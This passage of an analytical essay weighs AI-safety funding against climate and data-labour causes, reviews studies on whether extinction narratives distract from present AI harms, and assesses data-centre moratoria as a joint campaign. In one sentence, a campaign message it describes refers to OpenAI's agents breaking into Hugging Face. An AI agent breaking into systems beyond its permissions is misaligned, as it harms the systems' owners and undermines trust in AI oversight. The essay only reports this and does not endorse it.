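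Davies and Birtwistle are most persuasive on who decides which harms are significant. They warned that important harms could be overlooked if the people affected are not central to AI governance, and poor labour practices in AI's supply chain mostly affect low-income workers in poorer countries. The way the safety report and the UN panel treat data labour fits that warning, even though both involve experts from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Including experts from these regions may not be enough, since a professor from Nairobi can have almost as little experience of an annotator's job as one from Montreal.

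### How the EU divides the same subjects

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that companies can use to comply with the EU AI Act, makes a similar choice. It specifies four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these is a harm of producing AI, though companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

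This follows from the Act itself, which ties systemic risk to a model's most powerful capabilities.

However, elsewhere in the same Act, EU lawmakers required developers to report on their energy use. Bengio and his co-authors criticised this kind of rule for focusing on training, since Google and Meta had reported that 60% to 70% of their AI energy was used to run models. The requirement is incomplete, but unlike the safety report's footnote, it gives regulators a specific rule to strengthen.

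## Funding for climate, AI safety and data workers compared

Funding, like coverage in official reports, is a sign of whether other people are working on a problem. The funding figures for climate change support premise 8, that production harms already get more attention than catastrophic AI risk, but the figures for data labour count against it.

### Why a funding gap should matter

The usual reason for thinking that extra money does less good in a crowded field is that funders take the best opportunities first. How much less depends on how quickly the opportunities get worse. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of resources does the same amount of good. If R is the money already spent and k is a constant that reflects the problem's scale and solvability, then:

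- Total good done = k × ln(R)
- Good done by the next dollar = k ÷ R

If doubling the funding for either of two problems does the same amount of good, whatever their current funding, then going from $1 million to $2 million on one achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion on the other. Each added dollar therefore does a thousand times as much good in the smaller field. Likewise, if one problem has a tenth of the other's funding, the next dollar spent on it does ten times as much good.

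Cotton-Barratt's derivation gives the same pattern for research problems of unknown difficulty, but his R is all the money spent so far, while most published figures cover a single year. Two fields that each spend $100 million this year look equally neglected in those figures, even if one has done so for twenty years and the other has just started. Annual figures therefore probably understate how crowded climate work is compared with AI safety.

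### Climate and AI safety

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024 to limit climate change, or about 2.1% of all philanthropy worldwide. In *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, Menon and Dooley (2026) report that about $6 billion of this came from foundations, more than twice as much as in 2020. They don't have full figures for 2025, but early signs suggest funding held steady or rose.

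Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026.

The best source on AI safety funding as a whole is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders compiled by a platform that also makes grants. Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to each other, and because $250 million of the 2026 figure is a guess about the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't published a list of its AI safety grants. The totals also leave out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety research.

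Even so, climate philanthropy in 2024 was 6 to 10 times as large as the 2026 total for AI safety and 21 to 32 times as large as the 2025 total, so Premise 8 holds for climate change as a whole. Counting commercial money would make the gap far larger, since Menon puts global investment in clean energy at $2.2 trillion in 2025. That money arguably should count, because a solar farm built for profit cuts emissions as much as one built by a charity, but then AI companies' spending on safety should count too.

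### Money for data workers

Nobody seems to publish a total for data labour, so the best available method is to add up a few organisations.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies AI with and for marginalised communities. The Ford Foundation granted it $1.1 million for October 2023 to September 2025 (*Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*) and $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026 (*General Support*). The MacArthur Foundation granted it another $800,000 over 22 months, starting in 2025 (*The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*). Spread evenly over their terms, the two grants that began in 2025 come to about $1.15 million a year.

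Only part of this funding helps data workers. MacArthur describes three areas of work at DAIR: data that marginalised groups can use to campaign, research methods that don't exploit communities, and alternative visions of technology. A further $1 million grant from Ford, *Core support for the Huniki Federation initiative*, is for African language technology start-ups.

Foxglove, which supports the Kenyan moderators' lawsuit, had an income of £1.29 million (about $1.6 million) and seven staff in the year to June 2024, according to its *Report and Accounts* (2025). The accounts don't separate its work for tech workers from its other work, but the Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Tech Worker Justice Lab* records $460,000 for Foxglove's lab and a fellowship over 2025 and 2026, or $230,000 a year. Ford gave the lab $400,000 over the previous two years.

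Funding for workers' own associations is even harder to measure. Kenya's Data Labelers Association gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, but its budget does not seem to be public. The size of the problem is also unclear. WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* notes that there is little empirical data on what these workers earn.

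A much larger fund, Humanity AI, could change this comparison. Ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, plan to spend $500 million through it over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. This averages $100 million a year, but the money also covers democracy, education, security and the arts. The first $8 million of pooled grants included $500,000 for DAIR and $500,000 for the AI Now Institute's policy research on labour, climate and government, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. None of the grant descriptions mentions people who label data, though an open call for another $10 million might reach some of these workers' organisations.

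DAIR's two current general grants, its Humanity AI grant and all of Foxglove's income add up to about $3.3 million a year. This total overstates the two organisations' funding for work on data labour, but understates funding for the whole field because it leaves out unions, academic projects such as Fairwork, and any lawyers working for free. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which would fund DAIR and Foxglove at this rate for nearly fifty years.

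### Which total to use

A third option is to compare only the climate funding that concerns AI, a category between climate change as a whole and data labour. The most specific figure comes from the Climate Emergency Fund's *AI Data Centers*. The fund, which supports disruptive climate activism, aims to raise $4.5 million in 2026 for data centre campaigns. According to Common Dreams (2026), more than a third of the support it granted in the first part of 2026 went to groups planning campaigns around data centres and AI.

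The last column below assumes logarithmic returns and treats every problem as equally large and solvable, so it shows the effect of neglectedness alone.

| Money counted | Amount per year | Value of the next dollar, with AI safety as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, foundations and individuals, 2024 | $11.7–18.4 billion | 0.10–0.16 |
| AI safety, expected for 2026 | $1.85 billion | 1 |
| Clean electricity, foundations only, 2024 | $840 million | 2.2 |
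| Climate Emergency Fund's data-centre work, 2026 target | $4.5 million | 410 |
| DAIR and Foxglove | $3.3 million | 560 |

Clean electricity is the best-funded part of climate philanthropy, yet it looks more neglected than AI safety when it has its own row. Dividing causes finely enough could make anything look neglected. A donor could pick one poor person who receives no aid and call helping them an entirely neglected cause, even though helping them does no more good than helping their neighbour.

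A sensible total includes all the money that could do the same job. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so the right total for AI's emissions is all climate funding. A share of climate philanthropy equal to AI's share of global emissions would be $9 million to $35 million. Grants for clean electricity already fund much of the work of reducing AI's emissions, though they don't mention AI.

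Local harms are different, because a grant for solar power in India won't refill a well in Mexico. These harms seem to get little money. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funders’ briefing* reports that only 2% of grants on technology and society go to technology's environmental impacts. But funding for them is also easy to overcount. The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* links foreign donors to opposition to data centres through their grants to groups behind a letter on the subject. One of those donors, the Wyss Foundation, says its grants were unrelated to the letter.

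For data labour, the nearest larger field is the labour movement. A union in another industry might win a useful precedent, but it doesn't negotiate a labeller's pay or provide counselling, so most of its budget shouldn't count as funding for data labour. Even if data labour received $20 million a year, the next dollar spent on it would have a more than 90-fold advantage over AI safety on neglectedness, so premise 8 fails here.

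### How much scale it takes to outweigh neglect

The priority claim could still be true of data labour, because catastrophic risk is so much larger. A 1% chance of extinction over 20 years averages 4.1 million deaths a year. Dividing by the funding ratio of 560 gives about 7,300. If the two problems are equally solvable, the next dollar should go to data labour only if its harms are at least as bad as 7,300 deaths a year.

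Suppose, for illustration, that ten cases of lasting, severe PTSD are as bad as one death. Data labour would then have to cause 73,000 such cases a year to reach the threshold. Facebook's former moderators in Nairobi had about 117 severe cases over roughly four years, or about 29 a year, so it would take some 2,500 sites as harmful as Nairobi's to reach 73,000. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the threshold falls to 73 deaths or 730 cases a year, which is about 25 such sites.

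The first number seems too high for data labour and the second seems quite possible, although much of the work involves nothing disturbing and low pay is also a harm. Someone who puts the risk near 1% can accept that data labour is badly neglected and still give to AI safety, but someone who puts it near 1 in 10,000 and counts only people alive today probably can't. Counting future generations would favour AI safety again for almost anyone who accepts Bostrom's kind of calculation.

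The size of the donation matters too. The 560-fold advantage applies only to small gifts, because a large one would quickly use up the best opportunities in a field with $3.3 million. Under logarithmic returns, a gift of x does k × ln((R + x) ÷ R) of good, which gives:

| Size of gift | Advantage of data labour over AI safety, before scale |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 490 times |
| $10 million | 260 times |
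| $100 million | 65 times |
| $1 billion | 13 times |

A small foundation and a billionaire could therefore agree on every fact and reasonably choose different causes.

### Thresholds and rising returns

The 1/R rule can also rank funding options in the wrong order. For example, two lawsuits for injured data workers might each need $2 million to reach a judgment and achieve nothing if the money runs out. If the first has raised $1.9 million and the second $100,000, the second is 19 times as neglected, but another $100,000 would fully fund the first and leave the second $1.8 million short.

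Workers' associations may have rising returns for a similar reason. A firm can ignore an association that 5% of its labellers have joined, but it can't easily ignore one that 60% have joined. Suppose the good done is kR², where R is the money spent and k is a constant. The next dollar then does about 2kR of good, so a tenfold funding gap makes that dollar ten times *more* valuable in the better-funded group.

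AI safety might have a threshold too, since a method that almost controls a dangerous system may be little better than none. But a threshold breaks the 1/R rule only if people have some idea where it is. The rule holds in Cotton-Barratt's model, which has a single all-or-nothing solution, because nobody knows what the solution will cost. The rule is therefore a better guide for alignment research than for lawsuits, because lawyers can usually estimate the cost of a trial to within a factor of a few, while nobody can say even roughly what it would cost to make superhuman AI safe.

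### Objections to neglectedness as a measure

Some critics within effective altruism would drop neglectedness altogether, partly because of the algebra. If nobody works on a problem, any spending is an infinite percentage increase and the formula breaks down. The terms that cancel also look arbitrary, since multiplying and dividing by the number of penguins in Antarctica would give the same answer. Defenders reply that the formula is meant for additions that are small compared with existing spending, as most donations are. They add that existing spending, unlike the number of penguins, is something people can look up and learn from.

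A more serious complaint is that the framework assumes diminishing returns, though whether they occur is an empirical question. Later projects may be cheaper because earlier ones built the tools, and a field may need years of groundwork before anyone can tell which opportunities are best. Existing funders may also have chosen badly. By one critic's count, only 4 of 76 British animal charities focused on factory farming, so a crowded field can still contain excellent, neglected work.

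The defenders answer that even funders who choose at random will take some of the best opportunities by chance. This is true, but it supports a much gentler decline than 1/R. If random choices have used up half of the opportunities, about half of the best ones remain.

Defenders also say that in a crowded field somebody else would probably have done the same work. The critics respond that this depends on how much useful work remains, not on how many people are doing it. A large field with two-thirds of its work undone has more room than a tiny one that is half finished. This seems right, and it explains why large problems can absorb so much money. It also means total spending is a poor guide without some idea of what the whole solution would cost.

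If tractability meant the share of a problem that the next dollar solves, multiplying it by scale would give that dollar's marginal value, and neglectedness would not be needed as a separate factor. It would instead be evidence about tractability, like political opposition. The earlier comparison with carbon worked this way, without using total climate spending. A donor could similarly estimate how many labellers would recover with $100,000 of counselling without knowing about Ford's grants.

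Defenders of using neglectedness accept that a direct estimate is better when possible, but they find one very hard to make for AI safety. Most people could only guess what share of the problem $1,000 would solve. It is a little easier to estimate what doubling the field's budget would achieve and then divide that by the budget. So the case for using neglectedness is strongest when there is little evidence about results. A member of the 80,000 Hours team has said that objections like these probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but don't reverse their ranking.

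### How growth weakens AI safety's own claim

The rule that favours AI safety over climate change also implies that AI safety is losing its advantage. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years. If the whole field had grown as fast, the next dollar would do about a sixth as much good as in 2024, assuming logarithmic returns. Manifund's totals more than tripled in one year, although some of that increase comes from funders with no figure for 2025.

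AI safety funders could reply that the problem has grown too. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster partly because transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts expected. But if estimates of the risk doubled while funding tripled, the next dollar would do two-thirds as much good as before.

Funding for AI safety may grow substantially. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) modeled scenarios for giving by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In the base case, available funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 amount. About $20 billion in unspent funds accumulates by 2032, and the field can't absorb the full annual amount until 2033.

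Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. Its 2027 figure already looks low, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than twice that amount in 2026, though Chuzeville uses a stricter definition of AI safety. If AI safety funding did reach $6.84 billion a year, climate philanthropy at its 2024 level would be only 1.7 to 2.7 times as large. Neglectedness would then give little reason to favour AI safety over climate change, and the case for doing so would depend almost entirely on scale and solvability.

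AI safety could stay short of people even as it runs out of good uses for money. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. One defender of the framework has suggested measuring a field's resources by multiplying its money by its number of people and taking the square root. If the good done is proportional to that, quadrupling the money without adding people doubles the value of an extra worker and halves the value of an extra dollar. A researcher choosing a career could then still consider AI safety neglected after a donor no longer did. The Data Labelers Association may have the opposite problem, since it had hundreds of members in its first week but has no known source of large grants.

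## Experiments on whether catastrophic risk crowds out concern for present harms

Catastrophic AI risk and production harms may compete for public attention as well as for money. Both sides of the argument over AI safety's scope often assume that one subject can gain attention only if another loses it. Experiments on public opinion give little support to critics' claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Some people in AI safety fear that taking on more kinds of harm would weaken their work on catastrophe, but this remains almost untested.

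### Two claims about cause and effect

*AI and the falling sky* gives an academic version of the critics' argument that existential risk grabs headlines and so diverts attention from immediate threats. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Distraction Argument" and extend it to talent and funding. As a causal claim, it implies that present harms would get more concern, money or regulation if people talked less about extinction.

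Newspapers might have ignored data workers even if they had covered extinction less, so heavy coverage of extinction and light coverage of data workers don't by themselves show crowding out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar problem with the claim that warnings of extinction feed hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the interest and investment, which then made more people worry about existential risk.

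The opposite fear is that adding production harms to AI safety's agenda would reduce work on catastrophic risk. Suppose an organisation moves 5% of its budget to production harms, roughly the share of pages in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that covered environmental risks. If the budget stays the same, work on catastrophe shrinks by 5%. But if the wider scope attracts 5.3% more money (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053), work on catastrophe loses nothing. So the disagreement is about how much the total budget would grow, and pointing out that resources are finite doesn't settle it.

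A wider scope could also do damage without using up resources. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concerns about AI ethics are "poisoning the well", because the word "safety" now puts off many American officials who might otherwise listen to warnings about extinction. A reader's comment on the post suggests that people who think the real problem with AI is some short-term harm will look for a way to fix it, and may then be happy for companies to build more powerful systems that avoid that harm.

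*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes two psychological theories that predict opposite results. Under the "finite pool of worry" theory, people can only worry so much, so a new threat pushes out an old one. Under the "affect generalisation" theory, worry about one threat spills over to others. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little evidence that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. But the pandemic affected everyone, so the study had no comparison group, and concern might have risen if there had been no pandemic.

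### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. Between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people through the online panel Prolific for three studies. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

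In each study, one group read five headlines about AI's existential risks, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. In studies 1 and 3, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In studies 2 and 3, they rated how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how significant they would be.

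The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If people had a fixed amount of worry, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table shows the results for those ratings. The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses, since running many tests will produce some effects by chance. Values below 0.05 usually count as significant.

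| Study and question about present harms | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2, likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2, impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3, capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3, capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3, likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3, impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

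Six of the seven estimates are positive, whereas crowding out would make them negative. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which critics would predict and which narrowly misses statistical significance. The third study used the same question and found a slight rise. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, so a drop as large as the one in the second study looks unlikely. A small drop is still possible, and the unweighted average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.16 points.

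Hoes describes the result more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the result when it claims that the existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate risks, because only the rise in the first study remains after the adjustment.

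The experiments also showed people headlines about extinction without taking any other news away, whereas a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave something else off. So the results are good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry, but they provide little evidence about news space, which is much closer to fixed.

The present harms Hoes and Gilardi name in their results are bias, misinformation, job losses and ethical issues. They don't mention environmental damage or data labour. It's reasonable to guess that catastrophic risk wouldn't crowd out concern about production harms either, but a data centre's water use may seem more trivial next to extinction than losing a job does.

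Clearer Thinking recruited 403 people in October 2025 for a study of 16 concerns about AI, but it too left out data centres' effects on the environment and local communities, an omission it acknowledged. Yet *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a poll from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), found that 72% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact and 41% are at least very concerned.

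### Searches after the 2023 extinction statement

*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) looks for crowding out in real events. Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the existential-risk camp. Existential risk got a burst of attention in spring 2023, ending with a statement in which leading scientists and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 issues, people and organisations, controlling for general interest in AI.

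His estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, the model implies these changes:

| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |

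Grunewald concludes that attention to existential risk has not reduced interest in current harms, with the possible exception of copyright. That conclusion is slightly generous, because the interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero. Of his topics, copyright is the closest to a harm of producing AI, since developers copy people's work to train their models. But searches for both copyright and AI ethics rose over the period, so even if the model is right, attention to existential risk only slowed their growth.

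Grunewald says that the model is not accurate, that it probably omits confounders (factors that affect both kinds of search), and that the evidence is weak. For example, if a big copyright lawsuit happened to start in a quiet week for extinction news, the coincidence could look like crowding out. In one of his own checks, the model implied that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. That makes little sense, so effects of around 0.1 may be noise.

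Grunewald also looked at policy. The Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI followed months of extinction warnings but still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Grants to AI ethics groups also continued. He counts the Bletchley summit as some evidence for the critics, because three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has since said he was wrong about the distraction argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him distinguishing between two kinds of distraction, in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, and among the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks neither has happened, and that the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since the executive order, even though they are unwilling to work together.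 This is one person's judgement, but it counts for more because he used to hold the opposite view.

### Research papers and campaign messages

The best evidence for the critics comes from academic publishing. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook AI ethics, which ended at 6.0%. At the mainstream machine learning and language conferences, the ethics share fell to 4.2%. But the number of ethics papers across all the conferences rose from 318 to 1,213.

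Very little of this research is about production harms. Silva counts 58 ethics papers mainly about labour and data work and 33 about environmental and societal impact, together about 2% of all ethics papers. Competition from catastrophic risk is unlikely to be the main reason there are so few. Most ethics papers were about other present harms, with 42% on fairness and discrimination and 23% on privacy and surveillance. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so the rapid growth in safety research was mostly in other subjects, such as interpretability, which tries to explain how models work internally.

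News coverage follows a similar pattern. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) ranks six kinds of AI risk by how often the news media cover them. Societal risks come first, existential risks fifth and environmental risks last. Stories about existential risks are too rare to have taken much space from environmental ones.

Campaigners have tested which messages about AI persuade people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Of the six themes tested, jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst. None of the themes was environmental damage or data labour. This method can't detect crowding out, because anyone who picks a message about jobs as the most compelling has to pass over the other three, even if all four worried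 them.

Trippenbach and colleagues still argue, contrary to the fear of dilution, that campaigns on everyday concerns would make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for rules that reduce its risks more generally. They didn't test whether such campaigns would create that demand.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is more directly relevant to the question of scope. In July and August 2026, the research firm played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions. The message that worked with all of them began with current problems, including data centres, then moved on to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. So a persuasive case for safety rules can mention a production harm. It is unclear whether mentioning data centres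 helped, since the message might have done even better without them.

### How to test the fear of dilution

A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that a campaign on present harms might weaken concern about extinction even if warnings of extinction don't weaken concern about present harms. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests how adding the harms of producing AI to a safety message affects support for work on catastrophic risk.

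A single experiment could test both claims. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about catastrophic risk, production harms, both, or something unrelated. The combined article would add passages on emissions and data labour to the full text on catastrophe, and neutral text would make the other articles equally long. Participants would then rate their support for various policies and receive a small sum of money, which they could keep or divide between an AI safety charity, a data workers' charity and an unrelated one. Because they could keep the money or give it to the unrelated charity, the total given to the two AI-related charities could rise or fall.

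If people who read the combined article gave less to AI safety than those who read only about catastrophe, that would be evidence of dilution. The critics would be right about data labour if the combined article's readers gave less to data workers than people who read only about production harms. The experiment would need to be large. Judging by its P-values, Hoes and Gilardi's third study could reliably detect a change of about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Detecting a change half that size would take about four times as many people, or roughly 19,000.

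Even a very good opinion experiment would not measure how institutions divide budgets, staff and report pages. An official can worry equally about emissions and loss of control but have only one vacancy, and so be able to hire for only one of them. Comparing institutions before and after they change scope is also hard, because other things can change at the same time. When the International AI Safety Report dropped environmental impacts, for instance, it also changed some of its authors and several other topics.

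A funder could get better evidence by randomising its calls for proposals. Half of the calls would ask for work on catastrophic AI risk, and half would ask for work on either catastrophic risk or production harms, with the same money available in each. Reviewers who didn't know which call a proposal had answered would judge its quality. If the wider calls brought in as many good proposals on catastrophic risk as the narrow ones, the wider scope would not have drawn good work away from catastrophic risk at the proposal stage. The experiment wouldn't test whether including production harms turns politicians against AI safety, because their view depends on what the whole field campaigns for and who its allies are.

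## Data-centre moratoria as a test of shared campaigning

Campaigning alongside environmental groups could be a good use of AI safety money, even for someone who cares only about catastrophe, if it made either catastrophic risk or environmental harm easier to reduce. The best test so far is the American campaign for moratoria, or temporary bans, on new data centres, which use electricity and water and supply the computing power for more capable models.

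### The proposals

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national ban on building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the ban would cover facilities that develop or run AI models at scale, plus any that draw more than 20 megawatts at peak and have high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Congress has not passed the bill.

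New York became the first state with a data-centre moratorium in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted new projects above 50 megawatts by executive order. The pause lasts until July 2027 and gives regulators a year to write environmental and energy standards (Sataua, 2026, *‘New York will lead the way’*). State legislators had already passed a broader version, and in late October New York City's mayor was still pressing Hochul to sign it (Yildirim, 2026, *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium*). Maine's governor vetoed a similar bill. Local pauses are much more common, and by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to adopt one (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

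In a May poll for the energy news site Heatmap, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national moratorium on data centres. More than 520 organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress for one in June, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Krueger (2026) reports in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November's midterm elections, and that Texas elected a governor who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium.

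### The case for joining

Voters who worry about power bills and voters who worry about extinction can support the same ban without having to persuade each other. The text of the Sanders bill (Office of Senator Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*) includes both concerns. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", and the next item is about a Louisiana data centre that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

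Some effective altruists have proposed using climate arguments to restrict large training runs. Most politicians don't expect AI to transform the world, so a campaign that first has to convince them it will may never get as far as asking for a law. A climate campaign doesn't need to convince them of that. It also puts the industry in an awkward position, because the natural defence of AI's emissions is that AI will be transformative, which is what AI safety campaigners want politicians to believe.

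PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, already encourages this kind of alliance. Its *Environmental impact of AI* urges supporters to talk with climate activists about shared concerns and calls a joint protest at a data centre a "game changer".

Data centres haven't become a partisan issue, judging by Republican support for a moratorium. Critics of the climate strategy had predicted that it would make AI risk partisan, since the climate movement is close to the Democrats. Their objection about national security is harder to answer. A strategy for reducing catastrophic risk has to work when the risk is real, which is when governments are most likely to see AI as a huge economic and military prize. Climate concerns often lose to national security even when much less is at stake.

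Supporters can reply that the first restriction doesn't have to be strong enough by itself, because a government that bans something to prevent dangerous AI can later extend the ban for the same reason. But this only works if the ban has that purpose. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that New York officials are studying data centres' effects on the electric grid, water, air quality and climate goals during the pause. If they solve those problems, they will have no reason to extend the moratorium, however dangerous AI has become.

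### What opponents of data centres want

Masley argues that the backlash is mostly about data centres themselves. When Gallup asked opponents in May to give their reasons in their own words, only 14% to 27% mentioned AI, depending on how far two of Gallup's categories overlap. The timing also fits his view. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since ChatGPT came out, while opposition to nearby data centres rose from just over four in ten to more than seven in ten between autumn 2025 and May 2026. He thinks years of alarming news stories about water and electricity explain that rise better than concern about AI does.

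Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI, instead takes the election as a sign that voters want a pause on AI development itself. He cites polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favour one. Both readings could be right, since someone can want AI paused and still oppose a data centre mainly because of its water use. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cites a Pew finding that living near an existing or planned data centre has little effect on people's views. That counts against the idea that opponents are mostly annoyed neighbours, but it fits Masley's explanation, because people near data centres and people far from them read the same news.

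The case for joining data-centre opponents doesn't require them to care about extinction, so Masley's polling doesn't refute it. But the polling does suggest that the alliance could be short. A developer that recycles its water and pays for its own power plant might satisfy many opponents, and AI safety groups would then lose their allies without gaining any control over AI.

### Do moratoria reduce environmental harm?

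A local moratorium can protect a town's wells, but it may do little for the climate if the developer builds somewhere else. The AI Now Institute supports a national moratorium but acknowledges in its guidance that city and county bans may push data centres into neighbouring areas with weaker protections. Masley says the big AI companies mostly don't fight local opposition and go elsewhere instead.

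Relocation can even raise emissions. Peter Gardett, who runs the energy research firm Noreva, told Heatmap that large data centres are moving to a strip of states from West Texas to Georgia, and that many developers want their own gas plants. Suppose a data centre would have used a grid that emits 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, but instead moves to a site with a gas plant that emits 0.4. If a share m of the blocked projects move like this, then:

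Change in emissions per kilowatt-hour = (m × 0.4) − 0.2

The ban cuts emissions only if fewer than half of the projects move. If the projects that move go to equally clean grids instead, it cuts emissions as long as at least one project is never built.

Nobody seems to know the real share. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* counts at least 25 projects cancelled in 2025, but some of these may have had a second site ready. The climate writer Bill McKibben, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, reports that developers may be seeking permits for a single data centre in four or five places, and that by one estimate there are five or ten requests to connect to the grid for every data centre that will be built. At that rate, only 1.2 to 2.4 of the 12 gigawatts of large projects waiting to connect in New York would be built.

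Some evidence suggests that the backlash does more than relocate projects. Gardett also said several large energy projects in PJM, the grid region that includes Pennsylvania, look fully financed but are on hold until investors know what will happen to demand from data centres.

A national moratorium would do more, because developers couldn't avoid it by building in another state. Common Dreams cites an estimate by the environmental group Urgewald that about 37% of gas plant capacity proposed in the past two years is linked to data centres and AI. Each one-gigawatt gas plant left unbuilt would prevent about 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, or 300 to 630 deaths at Bressler's rates, provided the data centre isn't built abroad instead.

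Even so, AI safety groups probably wouldn't add much to the environmental side of the campaign, which already has hundreds of organisations and majority support.

### How long would a ban delay AI?

A reader replying to *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that moving a data centre may be a victory for the people who lived near it but does nothing for someone worried about extinction. The reader adds that a local ban could be harmful if it pushes computing beyond the reach of local laws.

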